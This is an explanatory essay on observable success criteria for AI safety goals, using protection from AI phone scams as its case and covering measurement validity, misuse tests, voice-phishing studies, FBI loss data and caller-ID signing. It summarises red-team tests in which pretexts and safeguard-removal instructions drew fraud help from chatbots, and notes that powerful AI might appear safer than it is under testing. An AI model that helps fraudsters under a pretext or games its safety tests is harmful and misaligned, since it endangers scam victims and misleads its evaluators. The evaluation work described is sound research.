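# Observable Success Criteria for AI Safety: How to Test Whether a Goal Such as Protection from AI Phone Scams Has Been Met

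## What is an observable success criterion, and why do safety goals need one?

An observable success criterion states what must be true for a goal to count as met, worded so that a judge who had no part in writing it can decide from the evidence. The judge might be an auditor, a funder or a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). The methods for writing such criteria come mostly from older fields, such as psychological testing and the evaluation of government programmes. AI researchers have begun to borrow these methods because a goal like "make AI safe" doesn't specify what evidence would show that it had been met.

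Protecting people from AI-enabled phone scams is a smaller goal that makes the problem easier to see. In these scams, a criminal calls someone and pretends to be a relative, a bank or a government office. The criminal may use voice cloning (synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person) or caller ID spoofing (making the phone display a number the caller has no right to use).

Suppose a phone company releases a tool that listens for synthetic speech and warns the person who answered. The engineer who built it thinks the company's customers are now protected, because it catches most cloned voices in her tests. The head of fraud at a local bank disagrees. Just as many of his customers sent money to impostors this year as last year, and several ignored the warning because the voice sounded like their daughter's. Neither is wrong about the facts, and they would still disagree if they shared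 all their data, because she means by "protected" that customers have a working tool, and he means that they don't lose money to impostors.

Federal agencies have had a similar argument. In *Consumer Protection* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the FBI, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) teach the public about scams. The FTC alone held over 600 outreach events in 2023, but none of the three agencies had measured how its events affected the people who attended. FBI officials told the auditors that no methodology exists for measuring this, but GAO disagreed.

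### From a goal to something a stranger can check

A success criterion is observable if an outsider can obtain the evidence and judge whether the criterion has been met without asking its author what it meant. For example, a bank's head of fraud might require that fewer than one in a hundred impostor calls reaching customers during 2027 end in a payment, as measured by a survey of 5,000 customers. The bank's records show whether a payment left an account, but if nobody recorded the call, it is much harder to tell whether the voice was cloned. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) separates direct from indirect observables in AI systems. The same distinction applies to phone scams, since an observer can see the payment in a ledger but can only infer that the customer believed the caller.

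Operationalisation means replacing a general goal with something people can measure. For example, "protected" might become "share of impostor calls that end in a payment". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide the process into steps using a framework from the social sciences. The evaluator starts with a broad concept that has competing meanings and narrows it to an explicit definition tied to things people can observe. The evaluator then turns the definition into instruments (classifiers, scoring rules, instructions for human annotators), which produce the measurements. In their example, an evaluator wants to measure how much an AI system's output demeans social groups. The evaluator chooses the groups, finds in the research literature the linguistic patterns that make text demeaning (such as equating a group with an animal), has annotators count each pattern in each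 output, and adds up the counts. Wallach and colleagues use "operationalisation" only for the step from definition to instruments, but the word commonly refers to the whole process.

They complain that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, relied on crowdworkers who had only a loose definition, so each worker had to decide alone whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Writing the definition down as a separate step also makes it clear whether people disagree about the concept or the instrument. The engineer and the head of fraud disagree about the concept, so improving the detector's test data won't help them. If two people both wanted to count payments but disagreed about whether to use a survey or bank records, they would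 be disagreeing about the instrument, and evidence could settle it.

A success criterion for scam protection also has to define "scam". A Federal Reserve work group defined it as the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain. The FTC uses "scam" and "fraud" as synonyms. The FBI generally calls it a scam when the victim authorises the payment or willingly hands over information, and fraud when the activity is unauthorised. If a thief clones a customer's voice, rings the bank and empties the account while the customer is asleep, that appears to be a scam under the Federal Reserve's definition but not under the FBI's usual distinction. The FBI and the FTC used different categories and data to estimate scam complaints for 2023, and their estimates differ by a factor of about two. Bagdoyan (2026), in *Consumer Protection*, told Congress in March 2026 that federal agencies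 still had no common definition, and that the FBI had disagreed with GAO's recommendation to develop one. Using the terms interchangeably makes it much harder to tell whether the total has gone down, even if FBI officials say, with some reason, that it makes little difference to investigations.

### Proxies, and two ways for a measurement to go wrong

A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. For example, the number of scam complaints is a proxy for the number of people who lost money to scams. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure in AI safety tests, where researchers first turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of scenarios or prompts and then reduce the scenarios to model outputs and scores. In the engineer's evidence, a collection of cloned recordings likewise stands in for protection,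 and the percentage flagged summarizes the results. That percentage would not show whether the recordings are cleaner than audio from a real phone line or whether customers ignore the flag.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), on the evaluation of AI agents, lists several kinds of evidence for it, all of which apply to phone scams. One is coverage. A detector test that uses only English speakers in quiet rooms leaves out the harder cases. Another is agreement with an outside standard, such as whether customers who have the detector lose less money than customers who don't. A good measure should also correlate with measures of closely related things and not with measures of unrelated ones. For example, a quiz that plays ten scam calls and asks people to spot them gives full marks to anyone who answers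 "scam" every time, so it measures suspicion at least as much as skill. Mixing in some genuine calls from banks would expose this.

Such indirect checks matter most when the quality being measured can't be observed. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on measurement in economics, draws on the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who proposed validating measures of hidden qualities through a "nomological network". This is a set of expectations about what the measure should correlate with, what it should differ from and how stable it should be across settings. Trust is one of the paper's examples of a hidden quality, and a person's ability to resist a persuasive caller seems to be similar.

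Reliability is the degree to which different graders, or the same grader on two occasions, reach the same verdict on the same evidence. If two bank clerks read the transcript of a call and both conclude that the caller was posing as the bank, their agreement is slight evidence of reliability. A measure can be highly reliable and still have no validity. For example, the clerks could agree perfectly on how many warnings appeared on customers' screens and learn nothing about who lost money.

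To help graders agree, evaluators write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, sometimes weighted, for judging a piece of evidence. For a call transcript, it might ask whether the caller claimed an identity, whether the customer checked it independently, and whether money or a password changed hands. Wallach and colleagues advise giving annotators examples and counterexamples of each item and running pilot studies to find ambiguities. An LLM grader, also called an LLM judge, is a large language model that reads the evidence and the criterion and returns a verdict. This makes it feasible to grade, say, ten thousand transcripts overnight. A false pass is a verdict of "met" when the criterion is not met, as when the model counts the caller's identity as checked although the customer rang back a number the scammer had given her. A false fail is a verdict of "not met" when the criterion is met,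 as when the customer rang the number printed on her bank card but the model missed it.

### Goals, activities, outputs and outcomes

People who report on safety work often confuse goals, activities, outputs and outcomes. Governments have had to define most of these terms because they base funding decisions on them. Circular A-11, in which the White House budget office (OMB, 2025) tells US federal agencies how to report on their performance, defines a goal as the result toward which effort is directed, an output as the quantity of products or services that a programme delivers, and an outcome as the desired result or effect. The UK Government's definitions are similar, though an output there is a specialist product that a team hands over to users, and an outcome normally affects real-world behaviour or circumstances. OMB allows a count of activities as an output indicator, but for scams it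 helps to separate activities from outputs.

| | Phone-scam example | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer people lose money to impostor callers | What evidence would show it |
| Activity | A warning campaign | Whether anyone remembers the warning |
| Output | A detection tool, shipped | Whether people switch it on and heed it |
| Outcome | Fewer impostor calls that succeed | What caused the fall |

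Agencies understandably count activities and outputs, because the numbers are available immediately and the agency controls them. OMB accepts output indicators where there is evidence, or at least a clear argument, that they correlate with outcomes. It also recognises intermediate outcomes, such as the rate at which people adopt a safety practice, and suggests using them where a programme's effect on the final outcome is too small to detect or too hard to separate from other causes.

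The FBI and GAO disagree partly because they are talking about different outcomes. The FBI argues that nobody can trace an overall reduction in fraud to a talk in a community hall. GAO concedes that this may be impossible and wants to measure an intermediate outcome instead, by asking attendees six months or a year later whether a scammer contacted them and what they did about it. GAO seems to be right, at least about measuring knowledge, since the CFPB already uses tests before and after a course to evaluate Money Smart, its guide for older adults. The FBI's other objection, that it lacks the resources to follow people up, is harder to dismiss. A follow-up survey would also miss anyone who fell for a scam and still hasn't noticed.

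Counting final outcomes doesn't settle whether a policy worked either. The United Kingdom published a fraud strategy in May 2023. GAO reported that fraud was down 13 percent year on year in June 2023 and still falling in March 2024, then up 7 percent in June 2024 and up 19 percent in September. An evaluator would have judged the strategy a success in March 2024 and a failure six months later. The strategy is also unlikely to have caused the fall reported in June 2023, only a month after its launch. According to OMB's guidance, tracking an outcome cannot establish what caused it. To establish that, an evaluator has to compare people who took part in the programme with people who didn't.

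### Why safety goals tend to lack criteria

Failures are easier to describe than successes. Most AI safety programmes come with a story of disaster: someone deploys a dangerous model, someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), or humans lose control of their AIs. Stories of success are rarer and more contentious, because describing a good outcome means making claims about what is good for people, which others will dispute. Safety also requires avoiding every path to failure, while a single path to success is enough, so researchers who only list failures can address many of them without knowing how many remain.

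It is easier to describe a phone scam than to define successful protection from one. In a typical scam, a caller uses a cloned voice to ask a grandmother for bail money. If her phone blocks every unknown number, she will never hear from an impostor, but she will also miss calls from the hospital. Whether that counts as success depends on how much she minds missing those calls, which is a question about values that doesn't come up when we only describe the scam.

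Some people in AI safety have tried to define success. Their proposals include a method of oversight that keeps working as AI systems improve themselves, faster progress on uses of AI that help people coordinate and forecast, and, as a meagre last resort, a permanent halt to AI progress. The halt comes closest to being something an outsider could check, though someone would still have to define progress. Even with full access to the evidence, an outsider would not know when to count either of the other two as achieved.

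The other difficulty is that success in safety often means that something did not happen. A customer who hangs up on an impostor does not appear in the complaint figures, and FTC officials told GAO that no agency has found a way to measure how much fraud its education programmes prevented. The US Department of Justice estimated in 2015 that 15 percent of fraud victims go to law enforcement, so a month with few complaints may mean that people are safe or that victims are too ashamed to report.

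*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on the Cold Takes blog, contrasts AI safety with car safety. Car safety researchers can mostly test a design, change it if the test goes badly, and be fairly confident in it if the test goes well. A good result is weaker evidence for powerful AI systems because they might appear safer than they are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* adds that skill at olympiad mathematics is a contested but bounded idea, while the safety of a use of AI depends on the setting and the institutions around it.

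### Who uses the criteria, and for what

Funders use a success criterion to decide whether to renew a grant. Regulators use one to decide whether a company has followed the rules or whether the rules are working, and developers need one to decide whether to release, withhold or redesign a system. Forecasters, who put probabilities on future events, depend on criteria most, because they cannot use a question such as "will phone scams be under control by 2028?" until someone has fixed its wording and the source that will determine the answer. OMB similarly requires a performance goal to have an indicator, a target and a time period.

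The same criterion won't work for all of them. Wallach and colleagues stress that a measurement good enough for one purpose may not be good enough for another, and that the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes. The engineer's percentage is a sensible way to choose between two versions of her detector, but it is much too weak for a regulator to treat as proof that the public is safe.

The main difficulty is that a criterion has to be both specific enough to check and faithful to what people want, and improving it in one respect often makes it worse in the other. "Nobody is deceived by a cloned voice" is close to what people want, but no outsider could establish it. An auditor could easily confirm that "the bank shows a warning before every transfer above 1,000 dollars", but the bank could comply fully in a year when its customers' losses doubled. *What failure looks like*, an essay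 on AI catastrophe, describes the same problem on a much larger scale. It argues that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure" and that the result could be a slow-moving disaster. At a single bank, the head of fraud has to keep checking whether the bank's criterion still reflects what happens to its customers.

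## What would count as people being protected from AI phone scams?

In an AI phone scam, a caller with a synthetic voice and a spoofed number describes an emergency, such as an arrest or a frozen bank account, and asks for money or a password before the person has time to check the story. Sometimes a human criminal speaks through the synthetic voice. In other cases a language model holds the conversation, so one criminal can make many calls at once.

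Protection could mean something different before, during and after the call. Before it, an evaluator can ask AI models to help with a fraud and grade what they produce. During it, researchers can study whether people believe the caller and do what he asks. Afterwards, police and banks can add up the money lost. Figures for all three stages came out in 2026, and some are much more worrying than others. Testers for the UK government found that chatbots give fraudsters little help, while a survey of American adults found that over a third might do what a caller using a relative's cloned voice asked. Both findings can be right, because a chatbot's refusal doesn't protect people from a scammer who writes his own script.

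### What AI models will produce

Researchers at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI systems, tested 14 language models to measure how much help a fraudster can get from a chatbot. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) covers romance scams, impersonation of a company's chief executive, and identity theft. For each fraud, the researchers imagined three kinds of criminal: a lone person with few technical skills, a lone person who can program, and an organised group. Police and policy officials who work on fraud checked that the scenarios were realistic. None of them is strictly a phone scam, but impersonating a chief executive to make an employee transfer funds is similar to impersonating someone's daughter to ask for bail money.

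The institute's testers held conversations of twelve fixed requests, whereas many earlier tests asked a model for something harmful once and recorded whether it refused. The twelve requests cover six stages of a fraud, two for each stage, from planning and research on the victim to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. In one version of each conversation the user admits that he wants to commit fraud, and in the other he asks for the same information under an innocent pretext. The testers also tried adding instructions meant to switch off the model's safeguards. There were 1,674 conversations in all, containing 20,088 requests, and the testers ran each conversation five times because a model's answers vary.

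An LLM grader (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) then scored the answers from 1 to 6 on two rubrics, which the testers had written with law-enforcement experts. The actionability rubric measures how close an answer is to something a criminal could use as is. A refusal gets 1, generic information 2, a draft that needs more work 3, and material ready for use 4, while 5 and 6 are for software that carries out the task itself. The information access rubric measures how much the answer adds to an ordinary web search. The equivalent of basic search results gets 2, and detailed guidance that includes troubleshooting gets 4. The testers checked the grader's scores against those of human experts. On actionability, the grader agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other (0.72 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). On information access, the two levels of agreement were similar (0.79 and 0.76).

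The models looked fairly safe by these rubrics. Mai and colleagues found that 88.5 percent of answers scored 1 or 2 on actionability and 67.5 percent scored 1 or 2 on information access. Only 5.6 percent of answers contained ready-to-use material or worse, but that figure rose to 22.5 percent for the two "uncensored" models, which are freely downloadable models retrained to stop refusing. An innocent pretext made answers more useful to a fraudster, raising scores by an average of 0.86 points for actionability and 1.2 for information access. The pretext made the most difference for identity theft, where models refused almost every openly criminal request but gave at least basic information to someone who claimed to be doing security research. Instructions meant to switch off safeguards made almost no difference, though the testers tried only simple ones.

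The 88.5 percent is an average over the models, pretexts and frauds that the testers chose, so a success criterion based on it, such as "at least 95 percent of answers score 2 or below", would be a weak measure of protection. A fraudster can use whichever model and wording work best. The percentage would also have been lower for the same models if the testers had left out the openly criminal version of each conversation. A criterion based on the most helpful model that anyone can download would be closer to what people mean by protection, but much harder to meet, because a company can add safeguards to its own chatbot but can't take back a model that people have already copied.

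Uncensored models are only part of the problem. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for general readers, attributes the high-scoring answers almost entirely to open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) with weakened or missing safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with the full results, in which the uncensored models scored 4 or more in 10.7 percent of answers on information access, against 7.5 percent for all the models together. Since only two of the 14 models were uncensored, the rate for the other 12 can't have been much lower.

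The information-access scores also lack a proper baseline. The rubric compares each answer with what a web search would find, but nobody ran the searches. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that experts judged from experience what a search would have found. The results therefore show how useful the answers looked to experts, but not whether a chatbot would get a criminal any further than a search engine.

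For phone scams, the largest omission is audio. The institute tested only text, and it warns that AI-generated audio may give criminals a different amount of help. A chatbot that never helps a fraudster could pass every one of these tests while a separate voice model clones the daughter's voice. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are more useful as a baseline for later tests than as a description of what people can use now.

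### What people do when the phone rings

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) got six leading voice models, including Google's Gemini and the voices of ElevenLabs, a speech-synthesis company, to produce scam calls. (Voice phishing means using a phone call to trick someone into handing over money or information.) They tested the calls on 4,100 American adults and interviewed 12 people at greater length. Each survey participant heard one recording or read one transcript, then said whether they would do what the caller asked. The stories were a problem with a MasterCard account, a problem with a Gmail account, a request for a donation, a call involving the police and a grandmother, and a sister in distress. Some participants got a human caller instead, for comparison.

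Across all the calls, 16.5 percent of participants said that they would comply or that they were unsure. For the call from a sister in distress, which used a cloned voice, the figure was 36 percent. The odds of complying with that call were about five times the odds for the MasterCard call, while the Gmail call was no more effective than the MasterCard call. The average would have been higher with more emergencies and fewer account problems, so a criterion such as "fewer than 10 percent of people would comply" means little unless it specifies the calls.

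The participants were also responding to an imagined situation, with no money at risk and no sister in trouble. It isn't clear whether this raises or lowers the numbers. Someone filling in a survey has time to think and no reason to panic, so she is probably harder to fool than someone who picks up the phone at work. But answering "unsure" had no consequences, and some people who gave that answer would have hung up on a real caller. The voice presumably didn't belong to any participant's sister, so the study can't show how much more convincing a familiar voice would have been.

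Researchers can test actual behaviour, at least for email. In research by Heiding and Lermen, cited by Mai and colleagues, AI-written phishing emails deceived 11 percent of the older volunteers. This figure doesn't correct the survey's 16.5 percent, because the medium and the people were different. But it is a count of people who were fooled, which is closer to what the bank's head of fraud wants to know.

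The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive participants found the caller, whether or not they thought they were listening to an AI. But participants rated the caller's persuasiveness and their own willingness to comply in the same survey, and someone inclined to comply will naturally call the caller persuasive, so the two ratings may partly measure the same impression. The comparison with human callers is better evidence that the story matters more than the technology. When a human voice made the donation request, 32.6 percent of participants would or might have complied, which is close to the figure for the call in the sister's cloned voice.

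Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger at present is cheap automation, and that AI callers are not unusually persuasive. They estimate that a scammer who paid human callers American wages would lose $27 an hour. Three of the voice models would earn him $1 to $3 an hour, though he would first have to recover about $16,000 in development costs. This suggests that people could also count as protected if scam calls were no longer profitable. This would be hard to check, because the profit depends on how many people comply, and a survey can only record what they say they would do. Many criminals also don't pay American wages. According to the FBI, the gangs behind cryptocurrency investment scams use trafficked people as forced labour.

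#### Can people hear the difference?

Recognising a synthetic voice, which many people would count as protection, was difficult for the 22 American listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026). They heard 16 clips of the first ten to fifteen seconds of a scam call. Two AI voices and two human speakers read the same four scripts, once calmly and once urgently. The most common answer was wrong for six of the eight AI clips and five of the eight human ones. Listeners often said they were confident. They took pauses, "um"s and emotion as signs of a human, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both.

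On average, the listeners identified 37.5 percent of the clips correctly. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as reliably worse than guessing, but it may only reflect the scoring. Listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. Someone who flipped a coin for twelve clips and answered "unsure" for the other four would also score 37.5 percent on average. A better guide is a quantity called d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of giving one answer:

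d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of AI clips that listeners called AI, and the false alarm rate is the share of human clips that they called AI. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. If listeners call the same share of AI and human clips AI, the two terms cancel and d′ is zero, whatever that share is. In this study d′ was about zero, so listeners essentially could not tell the AI voices from the human ones.

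Heiding and colleagues got a similar result from far more people. Their participants correctly identified 70.3 percent of the AI voices but only 24.3 to 45.8 percent of the human voices, depending on the call, so they seem to have suspected most voices of being AI. The quiz of ten scam calls had the same flaw. People who often used AI were no better at spotting it than people who never did.

Training didn't seem to help much either. Nine of the 22 listeners in the smaller study had been through some kind of cybersecurity awareness programme, and they got 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group. With so few people, the study can't rule out a modest benefit. It also used generic commercial voices, so nobody had to judge whether a voice sounded like a particular relative. Still, the result is a reason to distrust a criterion such as "80 percent of customers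 have completed the course".

Even if people could learn to recognise synthetic speech, this would be an odd goal. A human impostor would still go undetected, and an honest bank might use a synthetic voice for appointment reminders. Some of the listeners labelled a clip "AI" only because they assumed that banks automate their calls. People need to know whether a caller is who he claims to be, and that requires a different test.

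#### Do warnings work?

A phone could also warn its owner during the call. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SCRIPTMIND* with 98 people in South Korea and a simulated scam. The caller claimed to be from the prosecutor's office and told listeners they were involved in a criminal case. He then set up a recorded interview, asked about their finances, and summoned them for questioning. One group got no warning, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and the third had an AI system that predicted at each stage what the caller would say next. The idea is that listeners who see the caller follow a predictable script will stop believing him.

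The listeners rated their suspicion at five points in the call. The groups didn't differ significantly at the first three, but they did at the last two:

| Stage of the call | No warning | Single warning | Running predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Caller summons the listener | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that a single warning has only a temporary effect, because the group that received one didn't differ significantly from the group that received none. Their figures seem to support a weaker conclusion. By the end of the call, people who had received one warning were almost as suspicious as people who had received predictions throughout, and scored more than a point higher than those who had received nothing. With only about thirty people in each group, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance.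 The warning also came at the fourth stage, so it couldn't have affected the earlier ratings, and a comparison over the whole call would dilute any effect it had.

It is also unclear how well suspicion protects people. For ethical reasons, the researchers had told all the listeners that the caller might be a scammer, so the listeners were on guard from the start. Bhatti and colleagues also describe experiments in which Tu and colleagues found that people often complied with scam calls despite saying they were suspicious. If the phone company adopted "warnings raise suspicion by at least one point" as its criterion, its warnings might well pass without protecting people. A test of whether the listener hangs up or refuses to give the information would be more useful and no harder to grade.

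The best version of the system distinguished scam conversations from genuine ones 98 percent of the time, compared with between 67 and 90 percent for three commercial chatbots that had received no special training. But the genuine conversations all involved a real police officer issuing a summons. Although that is a sensible comparison for a fake prosecutor, it doesn't show how often the system would interrupt a call from a hospital, or from a daughter who really has been in an accident.

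### What people lose

The most familiar way to measure fraud is to add up the money lost. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) does this using complaints from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). For 2025, the FBI counted 22,364 complaints related to AI, with reported losses of $893 million. Those complaints were about 2 percent of the year's total, and the losses were about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion reported.

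Very little of the $893 million was lost to scams that clone a relative's voice. AARP, an American organisation for older people, illustrates the figure with cloned voices in "family in distress" calls and deepfakes (realistic AI-made video or audio of real people) in investment schemes. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the total, while the FBI puts losses to distress scams at just over $5 million, and it isn't clear whether all of those victims mentioned AI. A government that promised to halve AI-related losses could succeed by tackling investment fraud alone, even if losses to distress scams rose tenfold.

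#### What the FBI counts as AI

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it refers to artificial intelligence. This rule is probably quite reliable, but it is much less valid as a measure of AI scams. It would presumably include a man who lost his savings to a fund that falsely claimed to trade using AI, and leave out a grandmother who was scammed by an AI voice but still believes that she spoke to a human.

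Losses to all investment scams exceeded $8 billion, far more than the AI-related losses, and the FBI says this demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. They may well not realise, but the difference doesn't demonstrate it, since many of the other scams may not have used AI at all. Complaints about government impersonation are similarly ambiguous. Only 260 of the 32,424 complaints mentioned AI, which could mean that few of these criminals use it or that few of their victims notice.

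The listening experiments are better evidence that victims can't know whether a voice was cloned. If people can't tell a synthetic voice from a human one when they are listening for the difference, a victim's memory of a frightening call is unlikely to establish which it was. Victims will also make mistakes in both directions. Listeners in both experiments often took humans for AI, so as more people hear about voice cloning, some victims will report a clone when the caller was a human with a convincing story.

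#### Why complaints can rise when fraud falls

The Justice Department's estimate that 15 percent of fraud victims go to law enforcement is more than ten years old, but AARP still describes fraud as often underreported. Underreporting makes trends in complaints hard to interpret. Suppose that 100,000 people lose money to impostors in a year and 15 percent of them report it, producing 15,000 complaints. A publicity campaign then teaches people both to hang up and to report. The next year there are 90,000 victims and 20 percent of them report it, producing 18,000 complaints. An agency that had promised to reduce complaints would have to call the campaign a failure, because complaints rose by a fifth even though fraud fell by a tenth.

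The opposite can happen too. If victims stop reporting because nobody ever gets their money back, the falling count produces a false pass.

Changes in record-keeping can be just as misleading. *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (Strozniak, 2026) reports that complaints about phishing and spoofing, a category that includes calls from fake companies, fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025. Among people aged 60 and over, however, the FBI's count for the same category rose from 2,856 to 48,064. This kind of fraud probably did not grow seventeenfold among older people while the total fell by more than a third. A change in how the FBI sorts complaints, or in how many victims give their age, seems more likely. Someone who saw only the figures for older people would think that fraud against them had risen sharply.

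The problem is worse for AI-related complaints, because there is hardly any earlier data. In its tables for people over 60, the FBI notes that it did not capture these complaints in 2023 or 2024. A criterion that required AI-related losses to fall would have to use 2025 as its baseline, which seems to be the first year the FBI labeled complaints as AI-related. Any increase in 2026 might partly reflect greater awareness of AI among victims and the staff who review their complaints.

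An outsider would also struggle to reconcile the figures. The FBI gives each complaint exactly one crime type, yet its counts of AI-related complaints by type add up to 13,496, almost 9,000 short of the total. The FBI reports 7,623 AI-related complaints that also involve cryptocurrency in one table and 8,712 in another. There may be a good explanation, and the FBI warns that its statistics are a snapshot that can change. But an auditor using them to check a criterion would have to ask the FBI what it had counted, and an observable criterion is supposed to make that unnecessary.

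### Choosing a criterion

The head of fraud wanted fewer than one in a hundred impostor calls to end in a payment. Checking this requires knowing how many impostor calls people received and how many ended in a payment. Heiding and colleagues know exactly how many people heard each call, but nobody paid in their study. The FBI knows about many of the payments, but not about the calls that didn't end in one. The AI Security Institute's tests involve neither calls nor payments.

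A survey of the bank's customers could supply both numbers, especially if the bank checked the answers against its own records. The survey would need to be large because sampling error can hide small changes. If 5,000 customers each reported one impostor call and 50 of them paid, the observed rate would be 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3 percent. A survey of that size could show that the rate had halved from 2 percent, but not that it had fallen from 1.1 to 0.9 percent. It would also miss customers who are too ashamed to answer truthfully.

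It is less clear whether the criterion should mention AI. There is a good case for counting every impostor call, since someone who loses her savings to a human impostor is no better off than someone who loses them to a cloned voice, and there is often no way to find out afterward which it was. The case for mentioning AI is that the total could fall even as AI scams increased. If the police closed several large call centres, for example, human-run scams might drop sharply while automated ones doubled. On balance it seems better to count all impostor calls when measuring harm, and to mention AI only in tests where the evaluator knows what produced the voice or the text. To check for a hidden rise in automated scams, specialists could examine a sample of real calls recorded with consent.

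The table below lists several readings of "protected". An evaluator can check the first few in a laboratory within weeks. The last would take a bank at least a year to check, but it is by far the closest to what the bank's customers would mean by the word.

| What "protected" means | Evidence | Baseline | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models don't help fraudsters | Rubric scores for the most helpful models that anyone can download | Ready-to-use material in 22.5 percent of answers from uncensored models (Mai and colleagues) | Cloned voices, and fraudsters who need no help with the script |
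| People can recognise a synthetic voice | d′ in a listening test with both human and AI clips | About zero (Bhatti and colleagues) | Human impostors, and honest callers who use synthetic speech |
| People would refuse the caller | What people say they would do after a recording or transcript | 16.5 percent would or might comply, and 36 percent with a cloned sister (Heiding and colleagues) | What they would do in a real emergency |
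| Warnings put people on guard | Suspicion ratings during a simulated call | At the end of the call, 4.43 without a warning and 5.63 with one (Kim and colleagues) | Whether they hang up |
| Scam calls don't pay | Estimated profit from an hour of automated calls | $1 to $3 with three of the voice models, before development costs (Heiding and colleagues) | Gangs with lower costs, and real rates of compliance |
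| Reported losses are falling | Complaints to the police | $893 million related to AI in 2025, with just over $5 million lost to distress scams (FBI) | Victims who don't report, or don't know that AI was involved |
| Impostor calls rarely end in a payment | A survey of customers, checked against bank records | None of these studies provides one | Victims who haven't noticed, and people who no longer answer the phone |

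## How far can a test show that a caller is who they claim to be?

Phone companies, banks and families check different things when they verify a caller, but they often describe the result in the same words. A phone might display "verified" when the phone company has checked only the number. A mother who sees that word might think it means the voice is her daughter's.

"The caller's identity is verified" could mean at least five things:

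- Nobody has falsified the number on the screen.
- The caller has the right to use that number.
- The organisation that the caller names is really calling.
- The particular person that the caller claims to be is speaking.
- The request is honest.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. A thief who calls from a stolen phone hasn't falsified its number, but he has no right to use it. A criminal who rents a number has the right to use it, but he can still falsely say that he works for the bank. A call can come from a company's head office while the speaker is a junior employee using a clone of the chief executive's voice. A grandson who needs money can call his grandmother himself and falsely say he has been arrested.

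The claims also don't build on one another. A daughter who has lost her phone might borrow a stranger's, so her mother sees an unfamiliar number even though the voice and the emergency are both real. A criterion that requires only "verified callers" therefore lets a company choose whichever claim is easiest to check, usually the one about the number, but whether a customer loses money depends on whether the request is honest.

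### How phone companies sign a call

In the United States, the main test of a phone number is STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards that phone companies use to sign calls. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), in which the Federal Communications Commission (the US telephone regulator) proposes stricter rules, explains how the system works. Before a company can sign anything, it needs a digital certificate. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the conditions for getting one, and 11 approved organisations issue them. After that, a call goes through four steps:

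1. The caller's phone company puts the call on its network and writes a short digital record. The record contains the calling number, the company's name, and an attestation, which is the company's statement of how much it knows about the caller's right to use the number. The attestation has three levels: A, B and C.
2. The company signs the record with a private key that only it should hold. The record travels with the call, along with the location of a matching public key.
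3. The receiving company uses the public key to check the signature. If somebody has altered the number on the way, the check fails.
4. The receiving company uses the result. It can pass the result to software that blocks or labels suspicious calls, or send the phone a mark indicating that the number is probably genuine.

A successful check proves which company signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that what the company wrote was true. For that, the receiving company has to trust the signing company's attestation:

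| Level | What the signing company asserts | Typical call |
|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, it has a direct relationship with the customer and can identify them, and it has verified that the customer is associated with the number | A mobile customer calling from her own number |
| B | It put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but it hasn't verified the link to the number | An office that got its numbers from a different company |
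| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or can't meet the conditions for A or B | A call from abroad |

Level A is a statement about a customer and a number. The signing company must know who its customer is, but the basic record doesn't include the customer's name, and the customer may not be the person speaking. The FCC's fact sheet *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) acknowledges that the system does not let people "know who is calling".

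A low level doesn't mean a call is fraudulent. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls might receive level C and that phone companies might then block them or mark them as spam. That would be a false fail, and it would harm deaf callers.

### When level A is wrong

Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded message) at level A. The calls displayed a spoofed number and played a deepfake of President Joe Biden's voice. According to the FCC, Lingo had relied only on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers. The signatures were presumably valid, so a receiving company that checked them would have found nothing wrong.

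Honest companies can also get the level wrong, because the company that signs a call often knows little about the caller. A business might get its numbers from one company and place its calls through another, which has no record of who holds the numbers. Or it might buy phone service from a reseller, and then the signing company may know the reseller but not the business.

The FCC gives two explanations for wrong attestations. It first says that the primary cause is a lack of specific rules about how a company may satisfy each level, but a paragraph later it says that the main cause is bad companies. Clearer rules would help companies that are confused about the levels but wouldn't do much to stop dishonest ones.

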